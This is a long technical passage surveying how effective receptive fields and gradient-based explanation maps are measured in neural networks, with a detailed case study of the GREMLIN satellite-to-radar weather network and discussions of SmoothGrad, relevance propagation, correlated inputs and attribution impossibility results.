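Spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps, need a spatial map for each time delay. In *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define each map as the derivative of an output at one time step with respect to the input at the same or an earlier step. They average the spatial maps over time to compare networks.

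Zhang and colleagues compared two spiking transformers with conventional counterparts. For each network, they set the incoming gradient to 1 at the central patch, across all channels and time steps, and back-propagated it for 60 inputs of random Gaussian noise. The effective receptive field of SDT-V1 looked markedly narrower than that of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. The field of Meta-SDT-S looked more like that of its counterpart, CAFormer-s18, but distant pixels had only a weak influence. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to the extra convolutions in the spiking versions, which give more weight to nearby pixels.

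This is weaker evidence than the neural-process comparison. Zhang and colleagues judge these fields from pictures, so the result depends on the colour scale. SDT-V1 also differs from ViT-B in more than its convolutions, and back-propagating from all channels at once lets gradients of opposite sign cancel. A trained network may respond quite differently to random noise than to photographs, though noise is a reasonable input for an untrained network.

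Spiking units add another difficulty because a pulse either happens or doesn't, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Software for training these networks normally substitutes a smooth slope during back-propagation, and a different substitute could give a different map.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the convolutions that mix channels with small networks that work on each pixel separately. They report that this made the receptive field more global, and that a version of Meta-SDT with one of the new blocks scored 48.9% on a standard object-detection test and 43.7% on a segmentation test, better than earlier spiking transformers. But a block that works on one pixel at a time cannot bring in information from further away. The most likely explanation is that removing the convolutions weakened the influence of nearby pixels, so the long-range influence of the attention layers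 made up a larger share of the map. In that case, a relative measure of size would grow even if no distant pixel had gained influence.

### Does a larger field make a better network?

Many papers treat a larger effective receptive field as an improvement in itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that detection and segmentation need a global field, and Luo and colleagues call a small one undesirable for tasks that need a lot of context. The second claim is easier to defend because it depends on the task.

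*Revisiting Neural Processes* provides a fairly direct test because its models have similar numbers of weights and were trained on the same data. The table gives their results on repeating curves, where distant observations should help most. A higher log-likelihood means better predictions.

| Model | Sensitivity within 1 unit after training | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SFConvCNP | 59% | −0.04 |
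| SFVConvCNP | 44% | −0.05 |
| SConvCNP | mostly local | −0.12 |
| TNP, a transformer | widely spread | −0.47 |
| ConvCNP | almost entirely local | −0.65 |
| CNP | 33% | −1.17 |

The worst model has the most evenly spread field. SConvCNP, whose field is mostly local, clearly beats the transformer, whose field spans the whole interval. Of the top two models, the one with the wider field does very slightly worse. On irregular curves, their shares are 70% and 96%, but both have a log-likelihood of 0.07.

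Distance still matters somewhat, since the top two models can use distant observations and slightly outperform SConvCNP on this task. The gap may be small because of how "local" is defined. The curves repeat every 0.5 to 2 units, so a window reaching 1 unit in each direction always covers at least one full cycle. A model confined to that window can learn the curve's shape if it has enough observations there. A fixed radius can show whether a field is large enough for a task only if the radius is chosen with that task in mind.

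In the grain-growth networks, a larger receptive field seemed to help mainly until the field stopped growing with depth. Field size was a poor predictor of accuracy in the photograph classifiers of Kim and colleagues.

Some designs use field size without trying to increase it. In an object detector, features from an early layer cover smaller parts of the image than features from a later one. Lee and colleagues average the early features over blocks twice as wide before the two sets interact, so that each pair covers a similar region. Adding their module to eight detectors raised average precision, a standard detection score, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The gains reflect the whole module, which also lets early features draw on information from later ones, but they show that matching field sizes can be a sensible design goal.

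A larger field is a reason to expect better results only if the network previously missed useful context. To support that expectation, a comparison has to show that the extra region contains information the task needs and that the network uses it.

### What to report with a size

For a reported size to be comparable with another, the paper has to give:

- the output that the researchers differentiated, and whether the weights were random or trained;
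- the inputs, including their number and any added noise;
- whether they averaged signed, absolute or squared gradients, and how they combined channels;
- whether they measured each map and averaged the sizes, or averaged the maps first;
- the cutoff and its reference, such as 1% of the maximum or half the total;
- whether the number is a radius, a diameter, the side of a square or an area;
- the theoretical field in the same units, and the distance that one pixel covers if the data has a physical scale;
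- the spread of sizes across inputs, and the strength of the gradients before any rescaling.

A curve showing the share of the total gradient within each distance of the centre is more useful than any single size, because readers can find the radius for half, 90% or any other share from it. A second curve, showing the average gradient at each distance on a logarithmic scale, shows a noise floor as a flat stretch. The two curves take up less space than a row of coloured maps, and readers can use them to compare networks whose fields have different shapes.

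## A worked case: the GREMLIN weather network

In 2020, Hilburn and colleagues presented GREMLIN's effective receptive field as a set of pictures, without giving a cutoff or a size. They also studied the network's use of spatial context in several other ways, so GREMLIN is a good case for comparing a gradient map with other evidence.

### The task and the network

Weather models forecast thunderstorms better when they start with the current storms in the right places. Ground radar locates storms well over the eastern United States, but mountains block its beam in much of the West, and most of the ocean is out of range. Hilburn and colleagues built GREMLIN to fill such gaps with data from the GOES-16 satellite. GREMLIN estimates composite reflectivity, the strongest radar echo at any height above a location, measured in dBZ. An echo above 35 dBZ counts as strong here.

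Estimating radar echoes from satellite images is difficult because the images mostly show the tops of clouds. A single pixel is informative only for echoes up to an estimated 20–25 dBZ by day, or 0–5 dBZ at night, but patterns across neighbouring pixels remain informative up to about 50 dBZ.

Each input image has 256×256 pixels and covers 768 km on a side. The encoder has three blocks, each with one 3×3 convolution that produces 32 channels, followed by 2×2 max pooling. The decoder has three blocks of convolution and upsampling, and a final 1×1 convolution merges the 32 channels into the radar estimate. The network has 47,457 weights. Hilburn and colleagues turned off the skip connections because they improved the results only slightly and complicated the visualisations.

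GREMLIN's training set contained 1,798 scenes from April to June 2019, from regions and days with many reports of severe weather. On the 448 July scenes used to check the network, its estimates accounted for 74% of the variation in reflectivity.

### How far the network could reach

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn give the theoretical receptive field as 48×48 pixels. Hilburn's doctoral thesis, *GREMLIN* (2023), describes the layers in enough detail to check this figure, and an exact count gives a slightly different size.

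The encoder's field is 22 pixels wide. The first decoder convolution combines three neighbouring cells of the encoder's output, which are 8 pixels apart, so the field grows to 38. Upsampling then copies each cell into a 2×2 block. Three neighbouring cells of the enlarged grid hold only two different values, so the second convolution adds 8 pixels, for a total of 46.

The third convolution also reaches two different cells of the grid before it. At half the positions along a row, those cells depend on the same part of the input, and the theoretical field stays 46 pixels (138 km) wide. At the other half, they add 8 pixels, making it 54 pixels (162 km) wide. The width therefore depends on where the output pixel falls in the pooling grid.

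Later work has treated this limit as a reason to change the design. Hilburn's tests on winter precipitation convinced him that GREMLIN would need a deeper network for large weather systems. *SRViT* (2024) uses a vision transformer instead, partly because convolutional networks have restricted receptive fields, and retrains GREMLIN's network on the contiguous United States as a baseline. Whether a wider receptive field would help with summer thunderstorms depends partly on how much of its current field the trained network uses.

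### SmoothGrad with very large noise

Hilburn and colleagues ran SmoothGrad from the tf-explain software package with 100 noisy copies and a noise level of 1.0. They had scaled every input to between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the noise equaled the full range of the data, whereas Smilkov and colleagues had recommended 10–20% of that range.

| Input | Values scaled to 0–1 | Standard deviation of the noise |
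|---|---|---|
| Shortwave infrared, 3.9 µm | 300 K to 200 K | 100 K |
| Water vapour, 6.9 µm | 250 K to 200 K | 50 K |
| Longwave infrared, 10.3 µm | 300 K to 200 K | 100 K |
| Lightning groups per km² in 5 minutes | 0.1 to 50 | about 50 |

The infrared scales run backwards, so that cold cloud tops have values near 1.

Hilburn and colleagues chose this noise level "extremely large on purpose", to make the map depend less on the chosen scene. It should do so, because if a scene's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise supplies about 92% of the variance in each noisy copy and leaves only a faint trace of the clouds. Between 62% and 66% of the noisy values fall outside the 0–1 range, and about half of the pixels without lightning end up with negative lightning values.

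The map therefore measures the network's average sensitivity when its inputs are close to random noise. It depends mainly on the architecture and the weights, and only slightly on the weather. This makes it suitable for estimating how far the trained weights can carry influence in general, but a poor guide to how far the clouds in a particular storm affected a particular pixel, because the noise determines which ReLUs and pooling routes pass the gradient. Averaging over the 448 validation scenes would also have reduced the dependence on any one scene, while keeping the inputs realistic.

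The paper describes a signed average, so gradients that change sign from one noisy copy of the input to another largely cancel. The published images combine all four input channels, so they don't show whether the receptive fields for lightning and infrared differ in width.

### What the maps show

The main figure has four maps for the same scene and output pixel (row 125, column 125), one from each of four networks with GREMLIN's architecture. One network was untrained, two were partly trained, and one was trained for the full 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. In every map, the influence lies inside a 53×53-pixel box. The region of strongest influence is much smaller than the box, especially in the trained networks.

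We can learn almost nothing about the weights from the box itself. The theoretical field of that output pixel is 54 pixels wide by the count above, and 48 by the companion paper's figure. In any network with these layers, whatever its weights, only inputs inside the box or within a pixel or two of it could affect that output pixel. The smaller bright region is the useful finding, but the paper doesn't measure it.

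When forecasters feed an observation into a weather model, they have to choose a radius of influence, the distance over which the observation may correct the model. Hilburn suggests that the size of the receptive field could guide that choice. Measuring the effective field would be useful here because the theoretical field gives only an upper limit on its size.

The maps also change with training. The untrained network's map is the most spread out, the partly trained networks' maps are concentrated near the centre, and the fully trained network's map is still concentrated there but extends somewhat further out. Hilburn and colleagues suggest that the network first learns to make a rough estimate from the nearest pixels, then learns to refine it with detail from further away. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn show the same contrast between an untrained and a trained network for another scene.

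The maps come from four networks with different random starting weights, not from one network at successive stages of training, so some of the differences between the maps could come from the starting weights. Hilburn and colleagues report that they ran many more experiments and found the trend typical, but they give no numbers.

### Why training might narrow the field

Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field of their street-scene network instead grew during training. Neither group tested why their results differed, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

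One possibility is that the networks' effective fields filled very different fractions of their theoretical fields before training. Extending the variance sum for random weights through GREMLIN's decoder gives the effective field of the output pixel in the figure a standard deviation of about 9 pixels. Four standard deviations cover about two thirds of the theoretical width. The street-scene network's effective field began at a fifth of its theoretical width, so it had far more room to grow. Two of the neural-process models, which began with almost uniform fields, also became more local with training.

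The tasks also differ in how much context they need. The cloud directly above a location is probably the best single clue to its radar echo, whereas labelling a patch of grey as road or building may require much more of the surrounding image.

The method could also produce part of the difference. Luo and colleagues counted pixels above a cutoff, while the GREMLIN comparison was made by eye. If training strengthens the influence of the central pixels, the outer ones look fainter by comparison even when their own influence is unchanged. The signed average may also hide some of the pixels' influence on the trained network's output.

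A fairer test would follow one network through training and plot its unscaled, absolute gradients against distance to see whether the outer gradients really fall.

### The authors' warnings

Hilburn and colleagues warn that their maps vary with the scene, the output pixel and the random noise, so they advise repeating the estimate with different choices of all three. A few isolated pixels are often very bright, but their number and position change from run to run, so they should not be given special meaning. The maps are fairly consistent in how diffuse the field is and how far it stretches from the centre. Hilburn and colleagues recommend treating each map as one random draw from a distribution, and not interpreting it pixel by pixel.

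Variation with the noise is sampling error, which averaging over more noisy copies would reduce. Some variation between output pixels is real, since the theoretical field alternates between 46 and 54 pixels. Variation between scenes is also partly real, and the large noise was meant to suppress it.

The warnings are appropriate for the method, but they also limit the conclusions readers can draw from the published maps. If the repeated runs agree, it is reasonable to make claims about the general spread of influence, but not to claim that one location matters more than its neighbour.

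### Networks that cannot use neighbouring pixels

The strongest evidence that GREMLIN needs spatial context comes from the networks that Hilburn and colleagues retrained with 1×1 kernels. According to the companion paper, they also shrank the pooling and upsampling windows to 1×1, so the networks could not use information from neighbouring pixels.

With the longwave infrared channel alone, switching from 1×1 to 3×3 kernels raised the detection rate for strong echoes in a representative scene from 0 to 0.24. However, 59% of the strong echoes that the 3×3 network predicted were false alarms, absent from the radar image. Hilburn's thesis gives this figure as 56%.

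With one channel and no neighbours, the 1×1 version can learn only a curve that converts a temperature into a reflectivity. It fails because the coldest cloud tops often don't coincide with the strongest echoes. A given temperature can occur above both heavy and light rain, so the best single estimate for it is somewhere in between. The network's small size is unlikely to explain the failure, since its roughly 5,400 weights are plenty for learning such a curve.

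Lightning can partly make up for the missing context. Across all validation scenes, the typical error for the strongest echoes was as high as 25 dBZ for 1×1 networks without lightning. Adding lightning lowered it to 15 dBZ, and also allowing 3×3 kernels lowered it to 12 dBZ. In the representative scene, lightning more than doubled the detection rate of the 3×3 network with one infrared channel. Lightning and spatial context both help locate the storm's core under a wide sheet of cold cloud.

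Hilburn and colleagues used artificial clouds to get some idea of which spatial patterns matter. They drew a broad, cold anvil (the flat top of a thunderstorm) with a small, colder dome on it, like those that form where a strong updraught pushes through the anvil. They varied the size, position, shape and edge sharpness of both parts over thousands of combinations. The radar estimates were highest for clouds with very sharp edges and a small dome near the edge of the anvil, and blurring the edges lowered the estimate.

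Sharp edges are differences between neighbouring pixels. If an output depends on such differences, its gradients can change sign with the direction of the edge, and signed SmoothGrad tends to lose this kind of influence. This makes it more plausible that the SmoothGrad maps understate GREMLIN's effective receptive field, although nobody has checked by comparing them with absolute gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

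Hilburn and colleagues also used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the estimate at one output pixel and works backwards through the network to the inputs. At each layer, it divides the value among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The version they used counts only positive contributions. Relevance is meant to measure what produced the present estimate, whereas a gradient measures how a small change in the input would affect it.

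When there was lightning near the output pixel, the relevance was concentrated where the lightning was, even in the infrared channels. When the lightning channel was set to zero and the calculation was repeated for the same scene, the relevance moved to places where the cloud temperature changes sharply. The companion paper and the thesis also list very cold cloud tops among these places. In all cases the relevance faded towards the edge of the receptive field.

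So the places that matter most depend on the scene, which is hard to see in a gradient map. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn computed saliency maps for the same network, without SmoothGrad, and got almost the same result for every scene. According to these maps, the most efficient way to raise the radar estimate was always to add lightning nearby. They attribute this to saliency maps using only local gradients.

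The shape of the lightning response probably adds to the problem. In his thesis, Hilburn fits average reflectivity to roughly the tenth root of the scaled amount of lightning. More than 60% of the fitted curve's rise occurs in the first 1% of the scale. A network that learned this curve would have a very steep slope where there is little lightning, and that slope would dominate the gradient in almost any scene.

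Relevance propagation depends on approximate rules designed for classifiers, so Hilburn and colleagues recommend reading only the overall trends in its maps. Each map also covers one output pixel in one scene, and the scenes a researcher examines may not include everything the network responds to.

### A regression version of GREMLIN

Hilburn later rebuilt GREMLIN as a regression to look for what these explanations had missed. He published the work as an article, *Understanding Spatial Context in Convolutional Neural Networks using Explainable Methods* (2023), and then included it in his thesis.

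He starts by calculating 64 predictors for every pixel. He takes each of the four input channels at four resolutions, from the original 3 km pixels to cells 24 km wide, and applies four fixed 3×3 kernels at each resolution. One kernel returns the value itself, two measure the change from west to east and from south to north, and the last measures how much a cell differs from those around it. The regression then uses the 64 predictors, their squares and all the products of two different predictors, which makes 2,144 terms.

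This model comes fairly close to the original network with less than a twentieth of its weights, though its average error is somewhat larger and it underestimates the area covered by the strongest echoes. A small neural network that uses the same 64 predictors does better on strong echoes. GREMLIN's accuracy therefore seems to require spatial patterns at several scales and a nonlinear response, but not thousands of different kernels.

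Hilburn then grouped the pixels by the values of one or two predictors and calculated the average reflectivity in each group. He did this for the real radar data, the original network and both simpler models. The results confirmed the three patterns he had found with relevance propagation: lightning, cold cloud tops and sharp temperature changes all go with strong echoes. They also revealed five more:

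1. Echoes are stronger when the temperature gradient has a southwesterly orientation.
2. Echoes are stronger where a pixel is cold at full resolution but the coarsest version of the image is warmer, which suggests a cloud edge nearby.
3. A cold longwave reading with a warm shortwave one reveals cloud edges that thin, high cloud hides in the longwave channel.
4. A small difference between the longwave and water-vapour temperatures marks deep storm clouds, which have stronger echoes.
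5. Cold cloud tops are more likely to have strong echoes when there is also a lot of lightning.

Relevance propagation had given some evidence for the last of these, because removing the lightning changed which infrared pixels mattered. Hilburn explains that the method was poorly suited to finding the others because it produces a separate map for each channel, which hides combinations of channels, and because a preference for one direction emerges only from many scenes. A receptive-field map would miss all five patterns because it records where influence comes from, not which combination of values causes it.

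The first two patterns are the most relevant to spatial context. The second suggests that GREMLIN uses the distance to a cloud edge, which requires information from well beyond the neighbouring pixels. A 3×3 kernel at the coarsest resolution spans 24 pixels, or 72 km. This suggests that the faint outer part of the original network's effective field could matter, though it does not measure that field.

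It is less certain that the original network works the same way as the regression. Hilburn points out that models with similar accuracy can rely on different calculations, and that his simpler models lack the network's stacked filters and decoder. The real radar data also show the same patterns, so any accurate model would tend to reproduce them, whatever it computes internally. The group averages show that GREMLIN's estimates follow these patterns, but changing the relevant input would test more directly why they do.

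Hilburn suspects that GREMLIN's bias toward one direction comes from wind shear, the change of wind with height, which stretches the anvil downwind and blurs the cloud's edge on that side. Shear over the training region tends to point in one direction. If GREMLIN has learned to use that direction as a clue, its errors should be larger in places such as the tropics, where the shear is different. Hilburn proposes testing this hypothesis by training models on tropical storms.

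## Where the gradient map and real influence differ

A gradient map can misrepresent how far real influence extends, even after averaging has made the map perfectly smooth. This can happen because the network saturates or because gradients of opposite sign cancel. There are also other causes, which apply even when every derivative in the map is exact.

### Many weak pixels acting together

Applying a cutoff to each pixel separately can hide the combined influence of many pixels with small gradients. Suppose the central pixel has a gradient of 1 and 2,000 distant pixels have gradients of 0.0005 each. A cutoff at 1% of the maximum removes all the distant pixels. Yet raising all 2,000 by one unit changes the output by 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1, as much as raising the central pixel by one unit.

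The sum works because a network of convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Kim and colleagues use this to write a classifier's output as the gradients times the pixel values, plus a constant. As long as the same units stay active, changing each pixel by $\Delta x_i$ changes the output by

$$\Delta y = \sum_i g_i\,\Delta x_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. Two thousand pixels is a realistic number, since GREMLIN's theoretical field contains between 2,116 and 2,916.

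The importance of the distant pixels depends on how much they vary together. If every pixel has the same standard deviation $s$ and any two of the $N$ distant pixels have a correlation of $\rho$, their joint effect on the output has a standard deviation of

$$0.0005\,s\,\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between distant pixels | Joint effect, relative to the central pixel's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
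| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even a slight correlation makes the distant pixels matter, and pixels in real images are often strongly correlated. For example, a sheet of high cloud cools a large area at once, and a drift in a satellite's calibration would shift every pixel's value.

The effect of distant pixels also depends on the signs of their gradients. If half of the distant gradients are +0.0005 and half are −0.0005, shifting all the distant pixels equally leaves the output unchanged, but brightening those with positive gradients and darkening those with negative gradients still changes it by 1.

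In this example, the distant pixels hold half of the total absolute gradient but only 0.05% of the total squared gradient. The sum of the squares gives the variance of the output when all pixels vary independently with unit variance. The sum of the absolute values gives the largest possible change in the output when no pixel moves by more than one unit. A field size based on squared gradients therefore leaves out influence that depends on many pixels changing together.

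The distant pixels would show up in a plot of the share of the total absolute gradient that lies within each distance. The curve would start at 50% and climb slowly to 100%. The faint background these pixels form would not shrink with more noisy copies, unlike the residue in signed SmoothGrad.

The cutoff can show whether any single pixel matters, which is useful if the worry is one faulty detector element. It is the wrong test for deciding how much neighbouring image tiles should overlap, because cutting an image into tiles removes all the distant pixels at once. A masking test, which replaces a whole region and measures the change in the output, suits that decision better.

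### Fields that change with the image

Networks that smooth photographs show how much a receptive field can depend on the input. In *Decouple Learning for Parameterized Image Operators* (2018), Fan, Chen and colleagues trained a 20-layer network to imitate L0 smoothing, a filter that removes small details and keeps major edges. A second network sets the first one's weights according to the smoothing strength the user wants. They back-propagated from single output pixels and kept every input pixel whose gradient was above 2.5% of the largest. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) presents the same analysis.

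The field of a point away from any edge grew with the smoothing strength, and most of it stayed inside the object's boundary. The field of a point on a moderate edge stayed small until the smoothing was fairly strong, and the field of a point on a strong edge was small at every smoothing strength.

At any one strength, all three points share the same weights, so the differences between their fields come from the image. The image determines which ReLUs are active, and therefore which routes carry gradient. The differences are also consistent with what the filter does. Flattening an area requires information about the colours throughout it, whereas a strong edge survives the smoothing, so its pixels can stay close to their original values.

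The pictures probably exaggerate the contrast, because each map's cutoff is 2.5% of its own maximum gradient. Suppose one output pixel is the average of 400 input pixels. Each input pixel has a gradient of 0.0025, so all 400 pass the cutoff. A second output pixel takes half its value from the input pixel directly beneath it and half from the same average. Its central gradient is about 0.5 and the others are 0.00125, so only the central pixel passes. The first measured field contains 400 pixels and the second contains one, although each distant pixel affects the second output half as much as it affects the first.

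The network receives a precomputed edge map as an extra input channel alongside the colours. A gradient taken only with respect to the colours would miss any influence that passes through the edge map, and this omission could matter most at edges.

Averaging over output pixels can completely hide differences in their receptive fields. If nine out of ten output pixels copy their input and the tenth averages 400 pixels, the averaged map has a peak of 0.9 and a value of 0.00025, or 0.03% of the peak, at the surrounding pixels. A cutoff at 1% of the peak then gives a field of one pixel, which is wrong for a tenth of the output pixels.

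The average is a defensible description of typical behaviour, and Hilburn and colleagues had a good reason to suppress the effect of the scene, since they wanted to study GREMLIN's weights. But to find how far influence reaches in particular conditions, researchers should first sort the output pixels into groups, such as clear sky, cloud edges and storm cores for a weather network. Reporting the spread of sizes within each group would show whether the groups are fine enough.

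### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can often get the same information from either of them. Consider two pixels $a$ and $b$ that are equal in every training image. These four networks give identical outputs on all such images:

| Network | Gradient at a | Gradient at b | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
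| y = (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 10a − 9b | 10 | −9 | 1 | 19 |

If $a$ is directly under the output pixel and $b$ is five pixels away, the first network has a receptive field of one pixel and the second has one that extends five pixels away. Their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either network.

Real neighbouring pixels are not quite identical, which limits how much the gradients of accurate networks can disagree. With a correlation of 0.98 and equal variances, $a$ and $(a+b)/2$ differ by only 10% of a pixel's standard deviation, which noise in the training data could easily hide. The fourth network would differ from $a$ by 180% of that standard deviation, so training would rule it out. The closer the correlation is to 1, the more the gradients can disagree.

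*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, or strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a faithful ranking puts $a$ first for one network and $b$ first for another equally good one, so it is not stable. Treating the two pixels as tied restores stability but makes the ranking incomplete. The core proof takes four lines and assumes only that there are equally good models that disagree about the order. Ties between adjacent pixels do little harm when estimating a receptive field, because people rarely need to know which of the two matters more.

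It is harder to establish how often trained image networks differ like this. Fan and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture on another smoothing filter, one trained on many smoothing strengths and the other on a single strength. The two matched the true filter almost equally well, at 35.5 and 35.8 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity. Yet their weights were nearly uncorrelated in 19 of the 20 layers and had a correlation of only 0.18 in the other.

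Two networks could have uncorrelated weights and exactly the same gradient maps, so that result doesn't prove that the maps differ. Reordering a hidden layer's channels, and the next layer's weights to match, changes the positions of those weights but not the network's output. Comparing the maps directly would show whether they differ.

#### Benchmarks with a known answer

Geoscientists have tested explanation methods on synthetic datasets built so that the correct explanation is known. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) generates the output from the input with a chosen function, so the true contribution of each input can be calculated for every sample. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the idea to convolutional networks that decide whether square or circular frames cover more of a 65×65-pixel image.

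According to the 2021 benchmark, the gradient and SmoothGrad may be suitable for estimating how sensitive the output is to each input, but sensitivity differs from attribution, which is each input's contribution to the output. If $y = 3x$ and $x = 0$, the sensitivity is 3, but $x$ contributes nothing to $y$. An effective receptive field describes sensitivity, so a poor attribution score is not a reason to reject a gradient map of the field.

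Correlated inputs complicate these tests as well. All the pixels of one frame switch on together, so a network may recognise the frame from only some of them. If a map then disagrees with the known function, the method may be wrong, or the map may correctly show that the network learned a different function that gives the same answers.

#### Grouping pixels into patches

Combining correlated pixels into patches removes much of the ambiguity. In the table above, the signed sum is 1 for all four networks because it measures the effect of $a$ and $b$ rising together, which is the only change in the data. The absolute sum ranges from 1 to 19. When the pixels in a patch move together, it is therefore better to add their signed gradients first and then take the absolute value of each patch's total.

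However, this removes any response to contrast inside the patch. The right patch size depends on how far correlations in the data extend, and a field can't be located more precisely than the size of the patches used to measure it.

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* examines how grouping input elements affects explanations of FogNet, a three-dimensional convolutional network that predicts coastal fog. The explanations were highly sensitive to the grouping, and relying on only one was misleading. The researchers recommend comparing several groupings, because where the explanations agree and disagree can reveal the scale of the features the network has learned. For a receptive field, that would mean repeating the measurement with patches of, say, 1, 4 and 16 pixels. If influence at a distance appears only with the larger patches, it probably depends on broad changes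 rather than fine detail.

If one network uses $a$ and another uses $b$, their maps should differ, and each map can still be correct for its own network. But one network's map does not measure the distance over which clouds or tissue carry useful information, because an equally accurate network's map might show a different distance.

### Grid patterns, borders and empty maps

Kim and colleagues traced the checkerboard in their gradient maps to odd kernels with a stride of 2. A single row of pixels shows how strong the pattern can become. With three layers of kernels three wide, a stride of 2 and all weights equal to one, the gradients of one output are

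$$1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 3,\ 2,\ 3,\ 1,\ 3,\ 2,\ 3,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The centre pixel has a value of 1, while its immediate neighbours have 3. On a two-dimensional image the values multiply, so the centre has 1 and its diagonal neighbours have 9. A cutoff set as a share of the centre value, like the 4.55% rule of Luo and colleagues, would therefore be nine times lower than the same share of the maximum. This is another reason to use the average of several central pixels as the reference.

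The pattern also appears in the gradients of a classifier's final output, so ordinary saliency maps have it too. Kim and colleagues conclude that such maps show which pixels contribute to the output, but not how important a pixel is in itself.

They measure the grid by averaging the absolute differences between adjacent values in the map. This average fell in every network they tested after they enlarged the odd kernels. It would also fall if the whole map became fainter, so dividing each map by its mean would make the comparison between networks fairer.

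Averaging the map over blocks as wide as the combined stride (8 pixels in the example) removes the grid, which is reasonable if the aim is only to find the width of the field. But the grid is useful for judging whether the network could miss a small object, so averaging is unsuitable for that purpose.

Max pooling leaves gaps in a single image's gradient map at pixels where a small change could affect the output. If the two largest values in a block are 5.0 and 4.9, the derivative of the block's output with respect to the second is zero, but raising that value by 0.2 would raise the output by 0.1.

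Near the border of an image, part of the receptive field lies on padding. An output pixel at the edge loses about half of its map, and one in a corner loses about three quarters. These pixels do depend on less of the image, but including them in an average makes the network's normal reach look too short. The padding values also affect which nearby ReLUs are active, so the rest of the map can have an unusual shape.

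When a map is empty, differentiating the value before the final ReLU usually shows whether the output depends on the input. Changing one pixel slightly and looking for a change in the output is less reliable, because rounding can hide the effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) found that varying a single input by less than 1% of its range sometimes did not change the network's output. Back-propagation calculates the derivative directly, so it can detect much weaker effects.

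### Gradients that change while the output does not

The gradient at one input can differ greatly from the gradient at an almost identical one. Take

$$y = x_1 + 100\,x_1x_2$$

at $x_1 = 0$. The output is zero for every value of $x_2$. But the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + 100x_2$, so it doubles from 1 to 2 when $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.01, and vanishes when $x_2$ falls to −0.01.

Signed SmoothGrad does not help here, since averaging $1 + 100(x_2 + \varepsilon)$ over the noise still gives $1 + 100x_2$. The average magnitude is much steadier, changing only from 8.0 to 8.1 when $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.01 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. However, its value mostly reflects the amount of noise.

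In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter a classifier's map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They adjusted the image step by step and limited how much any pixel could change. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the pixels that were strongest in the original map. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third increased the importance of a chosen region.

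A ReLU network's gradient is constant between kinks, so its derivative there is zero and gives no direction for altering the image to change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the alterations on a copy of the network with smooth units instead of ReLUs, and the altered images also changed the original network's maps. They tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and images from CIFAR-10. The altered photographs looked the same to a person and the network gave them the same labels, but their maps could highlight quite different parts of the picture.

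The explanation is similar to the one for weak pixels. Small changes in thousands of pixels can together move the input onto another linear piece of the function, where the gradient points in a different direction.

#### How much carries over to one output pixel

The same mechanism applies here because an output pixel is also a piecewise linear function of many inputs. In the weather network of Essafouri and colleagues, ordinary random noise was enough to move the gradient pattern, so no search for a harmful change was needed.

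The effect may not be the same size for GREMLIN. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the predicted label fixed, but the underlying class score could still change. A rainfall estimate has no separate label to hold fixed, so a fair version of the test would keep the estimate itself within a narrow tolerance. Also, no attack can extend the map for a GREMLIN output pixel beyond a box about 54 pixels wide, whereas a classifier's highlights can move across the whole photograph.

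Fragility is a serious objection to reading the details of one map, but a weaker objection to estimating a typical width from many. An attack that moves the bright spots within the field may leave its width almost unchanged, and distorting an average over 1,000 scenes would require altering many of them.

#### Changing the network instead of the image

The gradient map of a class score can change even when no prediction does. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function $h(x)$ to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $h$ to every map. If $h$ is five times the brightness of a distant pixel, that pixel's gradient increases by 5 in every class's map.

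In a network that labels each pixel as one of several organs, taking the gradient of a score before the softmax avoids vanishing gradients, but the map may include influence that all the scores share and that never affects the label. Taking the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores removes the shared part. With more than two classes, a natural choice is the chosen class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, though the class with that highest score can change from one image to another.

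This freedom doesn't exist when the output pixel is itself the final estimate, as with GREMLIN's reflectivity. If two networks give the same output for every input in a small neighbourhood, their gradients at its centre must be equal. Networks that agree on the real data can have different gradients only if their outputs differ on inputs that never occur. For example, if inputs $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, adding $k(a-b)$ to the output changes the gradient without changing the output on real data. This is the correlated-input problem again.

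Adding a constant to every input value, such as raising every temperature by 10, doesn't change the output or its gradients if the biases in the first layer compensate. The exception is near the border, where the zeros used as padding now represent a different temperature, so the compensation is no longer exact. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input value give a different map after the shift.

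### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some popular explanation methods can do no better than random guessing at questions about a network's behaviour. Their theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the network's present output and its average output on some reference data, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, it explains each function separately.

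Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change. SHAP averages the effect of including an input over many combinations of the other inputs.

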